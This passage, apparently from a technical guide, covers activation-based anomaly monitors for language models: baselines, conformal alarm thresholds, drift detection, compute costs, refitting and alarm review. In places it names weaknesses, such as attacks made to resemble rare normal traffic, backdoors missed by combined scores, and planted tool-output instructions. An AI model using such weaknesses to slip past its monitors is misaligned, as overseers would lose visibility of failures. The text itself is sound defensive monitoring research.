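A more basic limit is that two-sided scores only help when low values are rare among normal inputs. In the nine-feature example, harmful inputs have an average *D*² of 7.3. The most common value for normal Gaussian data is 7, so most of the harmful inputs would look ordinary under a two-sided score.

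Saghir tried a two-sided version of the Mahalanobis score that flags any distance rare among normal inputs. It raised the AUROC on hateful tweets from 0.406 to 0.494, which is still no better than chance, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. These figures come from a separate test that used different features and half the reference data.

### Comparing with trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a simple score that doesn't require a model of the activations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports several for its detector of wrong answers to trivia questions, including the lengths of the prompt and answer, the final punctuation mark and the number of digits. All were close to chance or weakly related to correctness in the wrong direction, while the detector had an AUROC of 0.858.

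The baselines were much stronger in a study of AI agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for silent failures, in which an agent stops without completing its task or reporting an error. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. A run counted as successful if it left the company's database in the correct state.

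The detector records the final-layer activation just before each of the agent's steps. It measures each activation's distance from the average for successful runs, using a diagonal covariance. A run's score is the largest distance at any step. The table gives AUROCs for 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
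| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance between text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model acting as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

On airline tasks, counting steps identified failing runs almost as well as the activation score did. Failing airline agents tended to work longer before giving up, while failing retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. The activation score's advantage over the step count was therefore much larger on retail tasks.

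To see what the activations added, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line predicting each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, then ranked the runs by the residuals. The AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so the score lost more than a third of its advantage over chance. In a separate check, they kept only the 73 failed and 62 successful runs without tool errors. The AUROC on these runs was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is weak but above chance.

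The correction accounted for transcript length but not for the number of steps, which was the stronger baseline. Each run is scored by its largest distance, so a run with more steps has more chances to score highly. If each normal step has a 2% chance of a high score, a run of 5 steps has a 10% chance and a run of 20 steps has a 33% chance. Replacing the largest distance with the average lowered the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.762 on one other set of runs, but from 0.810 to 0.651 on another. The number of steps may therefore explain some of the remaining signal.

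The researchers also tested agents that gave wrong answers to maths and finance questions. Activation distance beat transcript length in four of the seven combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in two.

Baselines are just as important when a monitor is used to identify the step where a run failed. Choosing the step with the most unusual activation was right for 53% of failures in one set of airline runs and 12% in one set of retail runs. Always choosing the last step was right for 88% and 96% respectively. This is largely because most of the agents had given up, with no single harmful action to find, so the researchers labelled the point of giving up as the failing step.

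### Testing several failures and reporting intervals

The best score can differ from one failure to another. The table gives length-matched AUROCs from Saghir's development data. The nearest-neighbour score uses average activations from the final layer.

| Anomalous group | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis on layer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
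| Jailbreaks | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Spam | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |

A developer who tested only on spam would choose nearest neighbours, the worst of the three on toxic messages. An average over the four groups would hide this weakness.

Small test sets add uncertainty. Saghir estimated it with 1,000 rounds of redrawing the examples in each group at random with replacement, repeating the length matching and recalculating the AUROC. The intervals given here cover the middle 95% of the results. On held-out jailbreaks, where matching left just 18 examples per group, the AUROC was 0.657 but the interval ran from 0.488 to 0.853. On held-out toxic messages, it ran from 0.374 to 0.540, so that result alone does not establish a reversal. The hateful tweets gave firmer evidence, with an interval entirely below 0.5, from 0.405 to 0.492.

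### A short checklist

Before relying on an anomaly score, developers should:

- Match normal and bad examples for length, topic and format, and confirm that length alone has an AUROC near 0.5 on the matched data.
- Decide which direction counts as anomalous before seeing the test results, and report any AUROC below 0.5 as it stands.
- Compare the score with a trivial baseline, such as the number of tokens or steps, and measure what remains after removing the baseline's effect.
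- Test several types of failure and report each one separately.
- Give an interval for every result, along with the number of examples left after matching.

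## Setting the alarm threshold

An anomaly score has no natural cut-off. A Mahalanobis distance of 70 or a log density of −9,000 describes how an activation compares with normal ones, but an operator wants to know the probability that the conversation is harmful. That probability also depends on how common harmful conversations are and how often they produce similar activations, and neither can be estimated from normal data alone.

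A developer can use normal data to estimate how often a normal input would score above a given threshold. The textbook method assumes that activations are Gaussian with an exactly known mean and covariance. The squared distance *D*² then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, 1% of normal inputs should have a *D*² above about 4,310.

This threshold is usually too low for real activations. Estimating the covariance inflates the scores of new inputs, and the formula can fail even when the covariance is known exactly. It assumes that deviations in different directions vary independently, so that large and small ones average out. If a normal input deviates by 3% more than usual in every direction, its *D*² rises from 4,096 to about 4,345, enough to raise an alarm. In one of Rippel and colleagues' tests, a threshold of this kind flagged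 nearly every normal product photograph.

### Ranking a score against normal ones

A safer method is to rank the new score among the scores of the calibration set. The conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of calibration examples. If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

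Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the guarantee that makes this useful. For a normal input and any α between 0 and 1,

Pr(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α

An operator who raises an alarm whenever *p* is at most 0.01 will flag a normal input with a probability of at most 1%. A new normal input comes from the same source as the calibration set, so its score is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the *n* calibration scores. The 1% limit holds for any anomaly score, even a random one, although a random score would flag bad inputs no more often than normal ones.

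The guarantee requires new normal inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Developers must also fit the density model and choose its settings before they use the calibration scores. A p-value of 0.005 means that at most 0.5% of normal conversations would get a p-value this low, not that the conversation has a 0.5% chance of being harmless.

### How many calibration examples

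A p-value computed from *n* calibration examples cannot be below 1/(*n* + 1). With 200 examples the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005, however strange the input. An operator who wants to flag only 1 in 10,000 normal conversations needs at least 9,999 calibration examples.

Even with that many, a single conversation would set the threshold, the highest-scoring one in the calibration set. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the actual false positive rate for any particular set can exceed α. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much this rate varies. For continuous scores, it follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. The table gives the range that contains the actual rate for 95% of calibration sets.

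| Target rate | Calibration examples | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 6% to 14% |
| 1% | 1,600 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.0003% to 0.037% |
| 0.01% | 999,999 | 0.008% to 0.012% |

As a rule of thumb, a reliable threshold needs about 100 calibration scores above it. The first row matches the setup of *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, which reported average rates near or above the top of that range.

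*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that a false positive rate measured on a test set is almost the same calculation as a p-value, so published benchmark results have the same uncertainty. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* set its 1% threshold on 2,160 safe conversations, about 22 of which scored above it. On new conversations from the same source, the false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

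Developers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a method for finding one that keeps the false positive rate within the target with a chosen probability. With 9,999 calibration examples and a target of 1%, raising an alarm at *p* ≤ 0.0087 instead of 0.01 gives about 90% confidence. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that covers every possible target at once, but it requires a larger adjustment. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

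### When bad conversations are rare

A monitor can meet its target even when nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them bad. Its monitor has 45% recall at a 1% false positive rate, about what the best combined monitor achieved in the benchmark. Each day it raises 45 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 2,200 is correct.

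The false positive rate would have to be about 4.5 in a million for half the alarms to be correct at the same recall. Calibrating a threshold for that rate would take at least 222,000 normal conversations, and recall would probably fall long before the threshold was that strict. In the benchmark's results, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% cut the recall of the guard model with a Mahalanobis score from 43.1% to 34.9%.

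Operators can also set a limit α on the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the day's *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags the first *k* conversations. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values this keeps the false discovery rate within the limit, on average over calibration sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration scores.

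In this example, though, the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing. With 206,000 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.9 in a million. To keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms, the procedure would need at least 486 conversations to outscore the entire calibration set. Around 49 normal conversations would do so on a typical day, so even if all 100 bad ones did too, the total would be only about 149. More calibration data would lower the minimum p-value, but the bad conversations would still have to score higher than nearly all of the 10 million normal ones.

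### Adding a second check

A more practical approach is to run a slower, more accurate check on the flagged conversations. In the table, this second check is assumed to confirm 90% of the true alarms it receives. In the third row, the first check has a looser threshold, with a 2% false positive rate and 56% recall. That recall is close to the benchmark's figure at the same false positive rate.

| Set-up | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
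|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 45 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
| Second check confirms 1% of false alarms | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Same, with a looser first threshold | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Second check confirms 10% of false alarms | 40 | 10,000 | 250 |

The second check runs on only 1% or 2% of the traffic, so it can use more compute, and the first check's threshold can be looser. But these figures are hypothetical, and the last row may be more realistic than the second row. The second check receives only the odd conversations, and a check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations could wrongly flag a much larger share of these.

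Developers add a density score to catch failures that a guard model misses. If the same guard model, or one trained on similar data, then reviews the alarms, it will tend to dismiss the ones raised by those failures. A better second check would be a human reviewer or a model that can investigate what happened, for example by checking whether a tool call succeeded.

### Testing every token

A monitor that scores each token repeats its test many times per conversation. If each token has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-token conversation is

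1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Keeping this to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per token, and therefore a calibration set of around 100,000 independent tokens. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the number actually needed is hard to calculate.

Developers can avoid the calculation by treating the whole conversation as one example. They record the highest token score in each calibration conversation and use those maxima to set the threshold. The monitor can still stop an answer partway through, because it can raise the alarm as soon as any token's score exceeds the threshold.

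Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm because the monitor checks more tokens. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% over 100 tokens and 63% over 10,000. A single threshold that gives the right average false-alarm rate will therefore flag long conversations too often. Using separate thresholds for short and long conversations fixes this, but each threshold needs its own calibration examples.

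### Combining layers

Checking several layers or running several detectors creates the same problem. If a monitor checks 32 layers separately and raises an alarm when any one looks unusual, each layer can use only 1/32 of the allowed false positive rate. For a total rate of 1%, that is about 0.03% per layer, which requires at least 3,199 calibration examples. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) divides the allowance less strictly by applying a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values from one input. It proves a limit on false alarms that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set in use, provided that set is large enough.

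The alternative is to combine the layer scores into one and calibrate a single threshold on it, which needs no correction for the number of layers. Developers can use any formula, including a sum, a maximum or a Mahalanobis distance computed on the layer scores, as long as they fit it on data separate from the calibration set.

The formula for combining layer scores affects which failures the monitor catches. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* found preliminary signs that jailbreaks cause the largest anomalies in early layers, planted instructions in middle layers and backdoors in later ones, which is a reason to use them all. But for one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, the combined score missed 10% of triggered prompts, while the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.989. A developer worried about such cases could allot half the false-alarm allowance to the combined score and half to the largest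 single-layer score.

### Adding a density score to a guard model

Guard scores and distances have different scales. In the MOOD benchmark, Mahalanobis distances were typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's raw outputs were much smaller, so the distance would have dominated their sum. The benchmark's combined monitor therefore multiplies the distance by a weight λ, chosen using only familiar conversations.

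Choosing λ to maximize recall on jailbreaks would make the monitor look good on jailbreaks but might make it worse on everything else. Developers still need to set the final threshold on normal conversations that weren't used to choose λ.

In a weighted sum, a wrongly low score from the guard model can cancel out a large distance. Separate thresholds prevent this. An operator who allows a 1% false positive rate could assign 0.8% to the guard model and 0.2% to the distance, and raise an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The total false positive rate is then at most 1%, whatever the correlation between the two scores. This reduces recall somewhat on familiar failures, because the guard model's threshold is stricter than it would be with the full 1%. Nobody appears to have compared the two rules on misbehaving language models.

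### Noticing that normal use has changed

All these thresholds assume that normal traffic still resembles the calibration set. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many ways a deployed system can drift, including new users, new documents to retrieve, changes to tools and refusal policies, and model updates. A model update matters most to an activation monitor, because it can change the activations for every conversation.

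*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated replacing a larger Qwen2.5 model with a smaller one in a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. The target was a miss rate of at most 10%. After the swap, the miss rate was 8.9% with a threshold calibrated on fresh data, compared with 15.4% with a threshold based on the old model's scores.

On a busy service, counting alarms is a good first check for a change in the false positive rate. A million normal conversations a day at a 1% false positive rate should produce 10,000 alarms, give or take about 100 if the conversations are independent. A rise to 1.05% would add 500 alarms, which would be noticeable within a day. Operators should compare the current rate with the rate observed just after calibration, not with the 1% target, because the calibration error could be larger than 0.05 percentage points. More alarms may also mean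 more attacks, so someone has to read a sample to find out whether false alarms have increased.

Smaller services have to collect evidence over time, which again means repeated testing. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that a daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year, and the expected number over that year is about 18. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common way to monitor language models that grade other models' answers, which is to repeat a standard test on a rolling window as each new grade arrives. This method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

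Combining many p-values into one test can raise the false-alarm rate, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration examples. They also give a corrected version of the method.

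### Sequential tests

Sequential tests let an operator check the evidence after every conversation. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one that keeps a running total, starting at 1. Each new p-value multiplies the total by 0.5/√*p*, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they should be when nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would be enough to reach 100.

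The total usually shrinks while traffic is normal, because most p-values are not small. The typical multiplier is about 0.82, so after 100 normal conversations the total is around 4 in a billion. If the traffic then changed, the total would take a long time to rise again. Newer versions solve this by mixing many tests that start at different times.

A fixed calibration set also breaks the guarantee. If the set contains unusually low scores, new p-values will stay slightly too small, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm for drift. Farran instead ranks each new value among all the earlier ones. But after a change, the new values join the comparison group, so the signal fades if the test does not detect the change soon enough. In simulations of a model whose predictions became miscalibrated, the method detected changes about as often as the strongest existing detectors, but it took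 much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input.

### Reweighting the calibration set

Some drift is harmless, and an operator may prefer to adjust for it. Weighted conformal methods give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. If *w*ᵢ is how much more common inputs like example *i* are now than they were at calibration, and *w* is the same ratio for the new input, the p-value becomes

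*p* = (*w* + sum of *w*ᵢ over calibration scores at least as large) / (*w* + sum of all *w*ᵢ)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration conversations are in Swahili, and Swahili's share of traffic grows from 10% to 50%. Each Swahili example then gets a weight of 5, and every other example gets about 0.56. The smallest possible p-value for a Swahili conversation rises from 0.001 to 0.005, and the calibration set is only as informative as about 360 equally weighted examples. Weighting can't help if the set contains no Swahili. The method also assumes that normal Swahili conversations produce the same scores as before.

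*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) tested weighted p-values on nine tabular datasets, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. On five of them, all with 703 or fewer examples for fitting and calibration, the standard weighted p-values detected nothing. On one of these five, unweighted p-values caught 28% of the anomalies. Smoothing the calibration scores into a continuous curve raised detection on that dataset to 35%, but it gives up the exact guarantee. *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that the usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also fails for weighted p-values in finite samples. A specialised procedure restores it.

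*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines weighting with a sequential test. One test monitors the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. A second test uses the weighted p-values to monitor the model's prediction errors, and raises an alarm if reweighting cannot account for them. Slightly brightening some of the photographs shown to an image classifier triggered an unweighted test but not the weighted one, while severe brightening triggered both. On three tabular datasets, the weighted test detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee.

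These results come from tasks where the correct answer soon becomes available, which is rarely true of a safety monitor. Without correct answers, a monitor can measure changes in its inputs or anomaly scores but not whether the new traffic is harmful. This makes automatic reweighting risky, because if a wave of attacks resembles a rare kind of normal conversation, the method will give that kind more weight and the attacks may start to look normal.

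Li suggests regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-graded items to tell whether the traffic or the system has changed. New traffic cannot affect those scores, so if they move, the grading model must have changed. This method correctly identified an update to the grading model in all 60 runs. Developers of an activation monitor could do the same with a few hundred stored conversations. If their anomaly scores change by more than rounding error, the model or the monitoring software has changed and the old threshold no longer applies.

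## Running the monitor: computation, upkeep and review

After setting a threshold, operators still have to run the monitor's computations, keep the monitor matched to the current model and deal with its alarms. Running the computations is often the least demanding of these tasks.

### Cost per token

A language model with *N* parameters does about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The estimate ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare safety classifiers at Anthropic.

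With 4,096-dimensional activations, computing a full Mahalanobis distance requires multiplying a vector by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This takes 2 × 4,096² ≈ 34 million operations, or about 0.2% of what the model uses. The table compares this with other scores, and its memory figures assume 32-bit numbers.

| Score, for each token scored | Operations | Share of the model's own | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
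| Linear probe, one layer | 8,000 | 0.00005% | 16 KB |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, one layer | 16,000 | 0.0001% | 33 KB |
| Full Mahalanobis, one layer | 34 million | 0.2% | 67 MB |
| Full Mahalanobis, 32 layers | 1.1 billion | 7% | 2.1 GB |
| Dictionary of 131,072 features | 1.1 billion | 7% | 4.3 GB |
| Nearest neighbour among 206,000 examples | 1.7 billion | 11% | 3.4 GB |
| Diffusion model with 3.4 billion parameters, one pass | 6.8 billion | 42% | 14 GB |
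| Guard model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 50% | 16 GB |

A monitor that scores every token by averaging a diffusion model's denoising loss over ten random draws needs more than four times as much computation as the language model. Scoring only the last token of a 1,000-token conversation, again with ten draws, would add 0.4% to the language model's computation.

A score that uses a guard model's activations, such as the Mahalanobis score in the MOOD benchmark, also requires the guard model's forward pass. The score adds almost no computation for a company that already runs a guard model. For anyone else, running the guard model accounts for nearly all the added computation.

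Measured overheads can be very low. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* scores every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt, and throughput stayed within 0.1% of its normal level on the two models measured. *Trust The Typical* runs three separate text encoders on the answer every 20 tokens as the model generates it. On an H200 GPU, this added 1.5% to the running time with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000. The overhead was low partly because the checks overlapped with the model's own computation.

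### Making the score cheaper

The simplest way to reduce computation is to score fewer tokens, for example only those in the prompt. Scoring every 20th token cuts the diffusion model's overhead from 42% to about 2%, but a four-token anomaly then has only a 20% chance of including a scored token. The activations of later tokens may still reflect the anomaly, since attention passes information forward.

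Developers can also use a score that takes less computation. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records each neuron's normal range of values, for example from its 1st to its 99th percentile. The anomaly score is the number of neurons outside their ranges. With these cut-offs, a normal input has about 2% of its neurons out of range, or about 82 of 4,096, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than that.

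Hinkamp and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabular datasets, where its average AUROC was at least 0.79. The best competitor, an autoencoder that took about 100 times as long, averaged 0.76. On astronomy images shown to an image classifier, the method had an AUROC of 0.963 and the autoencoder 0.186. They did not test language models. Like a diagonal covariance, the method's score cannot detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. It would probably suit the neurons inside a layer better than the residual stream, whose coordinates may have no meaning on their own.

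Another option is to train a small model to imitate an expensive one. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider need this because protons collide there 40 million times a second, and the first stage of selection has a few microseconds to decide which collisions to keep. Bollhalder, Canelli and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression*, started with a flow of 2.6 million parameters that scores each collision from 57 measurements. They then condensed it into a formula:

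1. They scored 2.8 million simulated normal collisions with the flow.
2. They converted each score to a rank on a logarithmic scale, so that one extra point means that a tenth as many normal collisions score as high.
3. They trained a network made of simple functions to predict these ranks, with extra weight on the rarest collisions.
4. They removed inputs and terms step by step. To decide how long the formula should be, they checked how often it selected the same normal collisions as the flow.

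The final formula has 577 operations and uses 30 of the 57 measurements. A programmable chip can calculate it in 42.8 nanoseconds. The formula matched the flow at detecting four kinds of simulated new particle that the researchers had not used in training. But the flow detected only 11% to 41% of these at a 1% false positive rate, and a formula that imitates it is unlikely to do better.

A formula for 4,096-dimensional activations would probably be much longer. A small neural network could approximate the score instead, as one did in earlier work with the same flow. Developers would have to test the network on failures as well as normal inputs, because it may match the score well on normal data but not on anomalies.

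### Getting activations out of the serving software

Companies run language models on software designed for speed, which may not expose activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that provides access to them in vLLM, a popular open-source program. Developers use a separate configuration file for each model to list the layers and token positions they want. The plug-in returns those activations with the answer or saves them to disk.

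A badly built connection between the monitor and the model can slow generation far more than computing the score does. Serving software often uses CUDA graphs, which record the GPU's instructions for generating a token once and then replay them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that this made a 7-billion-parameter model 1.26 times as fast for a single user on an H100 GPU, but only 1.03 times as fast on the slower L4. The usual code for reading activations works only with replay turned off. Adding a Mahalanobis score that needs 0.2% more arithmetic could therefore make each token take 26% longer on the H100. Ko and colleagues avoid this by including the step that records activations in the replayed instructions.

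Developers can also generate the text at full speed and process it again later with slower software that records activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) does this to study how models reason. The method works because each token's activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one pass over the finished text recovers all the activations. That pass roughly doubles the arithmetic and happens too late to stop an answer, but it is useful for building a reference set or checking a sample of traffic.

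Caching can also leave a monitor without some of the activations it needs. Many requests start with the same instructions, so vLLM can store intermediate results for blocks of text, 16 tokens long by default, and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way. This avoids repeating the work, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes, but the model computes no new activations for the reused tokens. A monitor that averages over the whole prompt would therefore miss those tokens, unless developers store each block's contribution to the average along with the block. A monitor that uses only the last token avoids the problem, since the model still has to process that token to continue the text.

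*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that turning on this kind of caching changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families. The activations may have changed only slightly, because a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that can alter all the text that follows. Still, developers should record their reference and calibration activations with the same software and settings they use in production.

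### Storage and privacy

One activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes about 8 KB. For a million conversations a day with 1,000 tokens each, saving one layer's activation for every token would take about 8 TB a day. Saving only the activation for the last token of each conversation would take about 8 GB a day.

Developers can fit a Gaussian without storing the activations. They can keep a running count of the activations, their sum, and the sum of the products of each pair of coordinates, and delete each activation once they have added it. These totals are enough to calculate the mean and covariance. Nearest-neighbour scores can't be calculated from such totals, so they require stored activations.

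Probes work because activations contain information about the text that produced them, so activations need the same protection as the conversations. Running totals over many users reveal much less about any one person. But developers need the original text to refit the monitor to a new model, and reviewers need the text of flagged conversations. A company that promises to delete customers' conversations after 30 days cannot keep them as a permanent reference set. It could use conversations written by staff or volunteers instead, though these may match real traffic less well.

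### Refitting after a model update

A density model fitted to one version of a language model may not suit the next, as EleutherAI's flows showed. Refitting the monitor should therefore be part of every model release:

1. Run the reference conversations through the new model, record the activations and refit the density model.
2. Check again that the chosen layer and token still work, using stored examples of known failures.
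3. Set a new threshold on separate calibration conversations.
4. Run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its alarms, and compare the alarm rate with the target.

Cunningham and colleagues used a trial like the one in step 4 for their classifiers, which ran on production traffic for a month.

Recording the activations takes fairly little compute. For 206,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for one data-centre GPU, this takes a little over two hours. Refitting a Gaussian adds almost no time, but retraining a large diffusion model could take days, which matters if the company updates the monitored model every few weeks.

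After a model update, any responses from the previous model in the reference set may not represent how the new one writes. Developers can have the new model answer the same prompts, but someone then has to check the answers. Otherwise, a fault introduced by the update could enter the reference set, and the monitor would treat it as normal.

### What happens after an alarm

The fastest response to an alarm is to block the answer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* proposes replacing it with a safe standard message before the user sees anything. At the method's false positive rates, this would block the answers to about one normal prompt in seven, which few services could accept. Blocking makes more sense when a failure would be very harmful and a false alarm is only a nuisance.

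The monitor can pause one of an AI agent's actions while the rest of its work continues. One example included with Ko and colleagues' plug-in uses a supervised probe to estimate, just before an agent acts, whether its next step will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. A density monitor could run at the same point and hold a payment or a file deletion until someone has checked it.

Most alarms need a second check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for their cyberattack probe, accepting prompts that score low, flagging those that score high and sending those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash checked about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. A density monitor cannot use the upper threshold in the same way, because a very high score shows that an activation is very unusual, and a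 harmless conversation in a new language could produce one.

Human review is the most expensive response to an alarm. If a service raises 10,000 false alarms a day and each takes three minutes to review, it needs 500 hours of review a day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. An automatic check that dismissed 99% of these alarms would reduce that to five hours. Reviewers should also read a sample of the dismissed alarms.

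Reviewers can work faster if they see more than a score. A monitor could show them the highest-scoring part of the conversation, the most similar reference conversations and, if it uses a dictionary, the features that contributed most to the score. Reviewers also need a way to record that a conversation is harmless but new.

### Adding harmless novelties to the reference set

Once reviewers have confirmed that a new kind of conversation is harmless, developers can add examples of it to the reference set and refit the model. In the earlier test, adding twenty examples removed most of the Swahili false alarms, but other monitors may need many more.

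With a single Gaussian, if *m* of the *n* reference examples belong to a new group, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the group's centre cannot exceed about *n*/*m*, however far away the group was before it was added. With 20 new examples among 206,000, this limit is about 10,300. Normal squared distances in 4,096 dimensions vary by only about 90, so conversations from the new group could still raise alarms every time. With 2,000 new examples, the limit falls to about 103, close to the normal variation. Developers who have only 20 examples can give them extra weight, or add a separate Gaussian for the new group that shares the existing covariance.

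New calibration examples should come from a random sample of normal traffic, scored after the refit, rather than from conversations that were reviewed because they raised alarms. Suppose 100 of 9,999 calibration conversations score above a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate. If developers add 100 harmless conversations that had raised alarms, 200 will score above that threshold. Recalibrating would then raise the threshold until the actual false positive rate was about 0.5%, and the monitor would miss more failures.

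Each approved example added to the density model makes the monitor accept more activations. Developers should rerun the monitor on their stored failures after each change and undo the change if recall drops. They also need a record of who approved which examples, so they can later remove any added by mistake.

### Learning from alarms automatically

*AdaptiveGuard* uses alarms to train a filter on what to block. The filter is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When its Mahalanobis score flags a prompt as out-of-distribution, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates the filter. The update trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

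The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the researchers had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. Training had also used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to help the filter separate ordinary text from unusual text, so the attacks in the test were not entirely new to the detector.

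The updates worked quickly. For each type of attack, the filter reached its best detection rate after between 2 and 38 examples, with a median of 2. LlamaGuard, a much larger guard model, needed a median of 4 with the same procedure. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary prompts was still about 85%. The small filter is also cheap to run:

| | AdaptiveGuard | LlamaGuard 1B | LlamaGuard 8B |
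|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check a prompt | 0.01 s | 0.25 s | 1.10 s |
| Time for one update | 0.60 s | 1.06 s | 2.04 s |
| Memory during updates | 1.3 GB | 4.0 GB | 27.1 GB |

The researchers updated the filter only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A deployed system would also flag harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the detector flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Training the filter to treat every flagged prompt as an attack would make it block normal requests, starting with the unusual ones. The system therefore needs a reliable way to check flagged prompts before each update, which the experiment did not include.

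### Probes already in use

Google and Anthropic have both built monitors around supervised probes, which are a useful comparison for density models. Kramár and colleagues' best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Cunningham and colleagues' system screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a combination of the two scores determines whether the system stops the answer. In the month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

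The table compares this system with three earlier designs. The vulnerabilities are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
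| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
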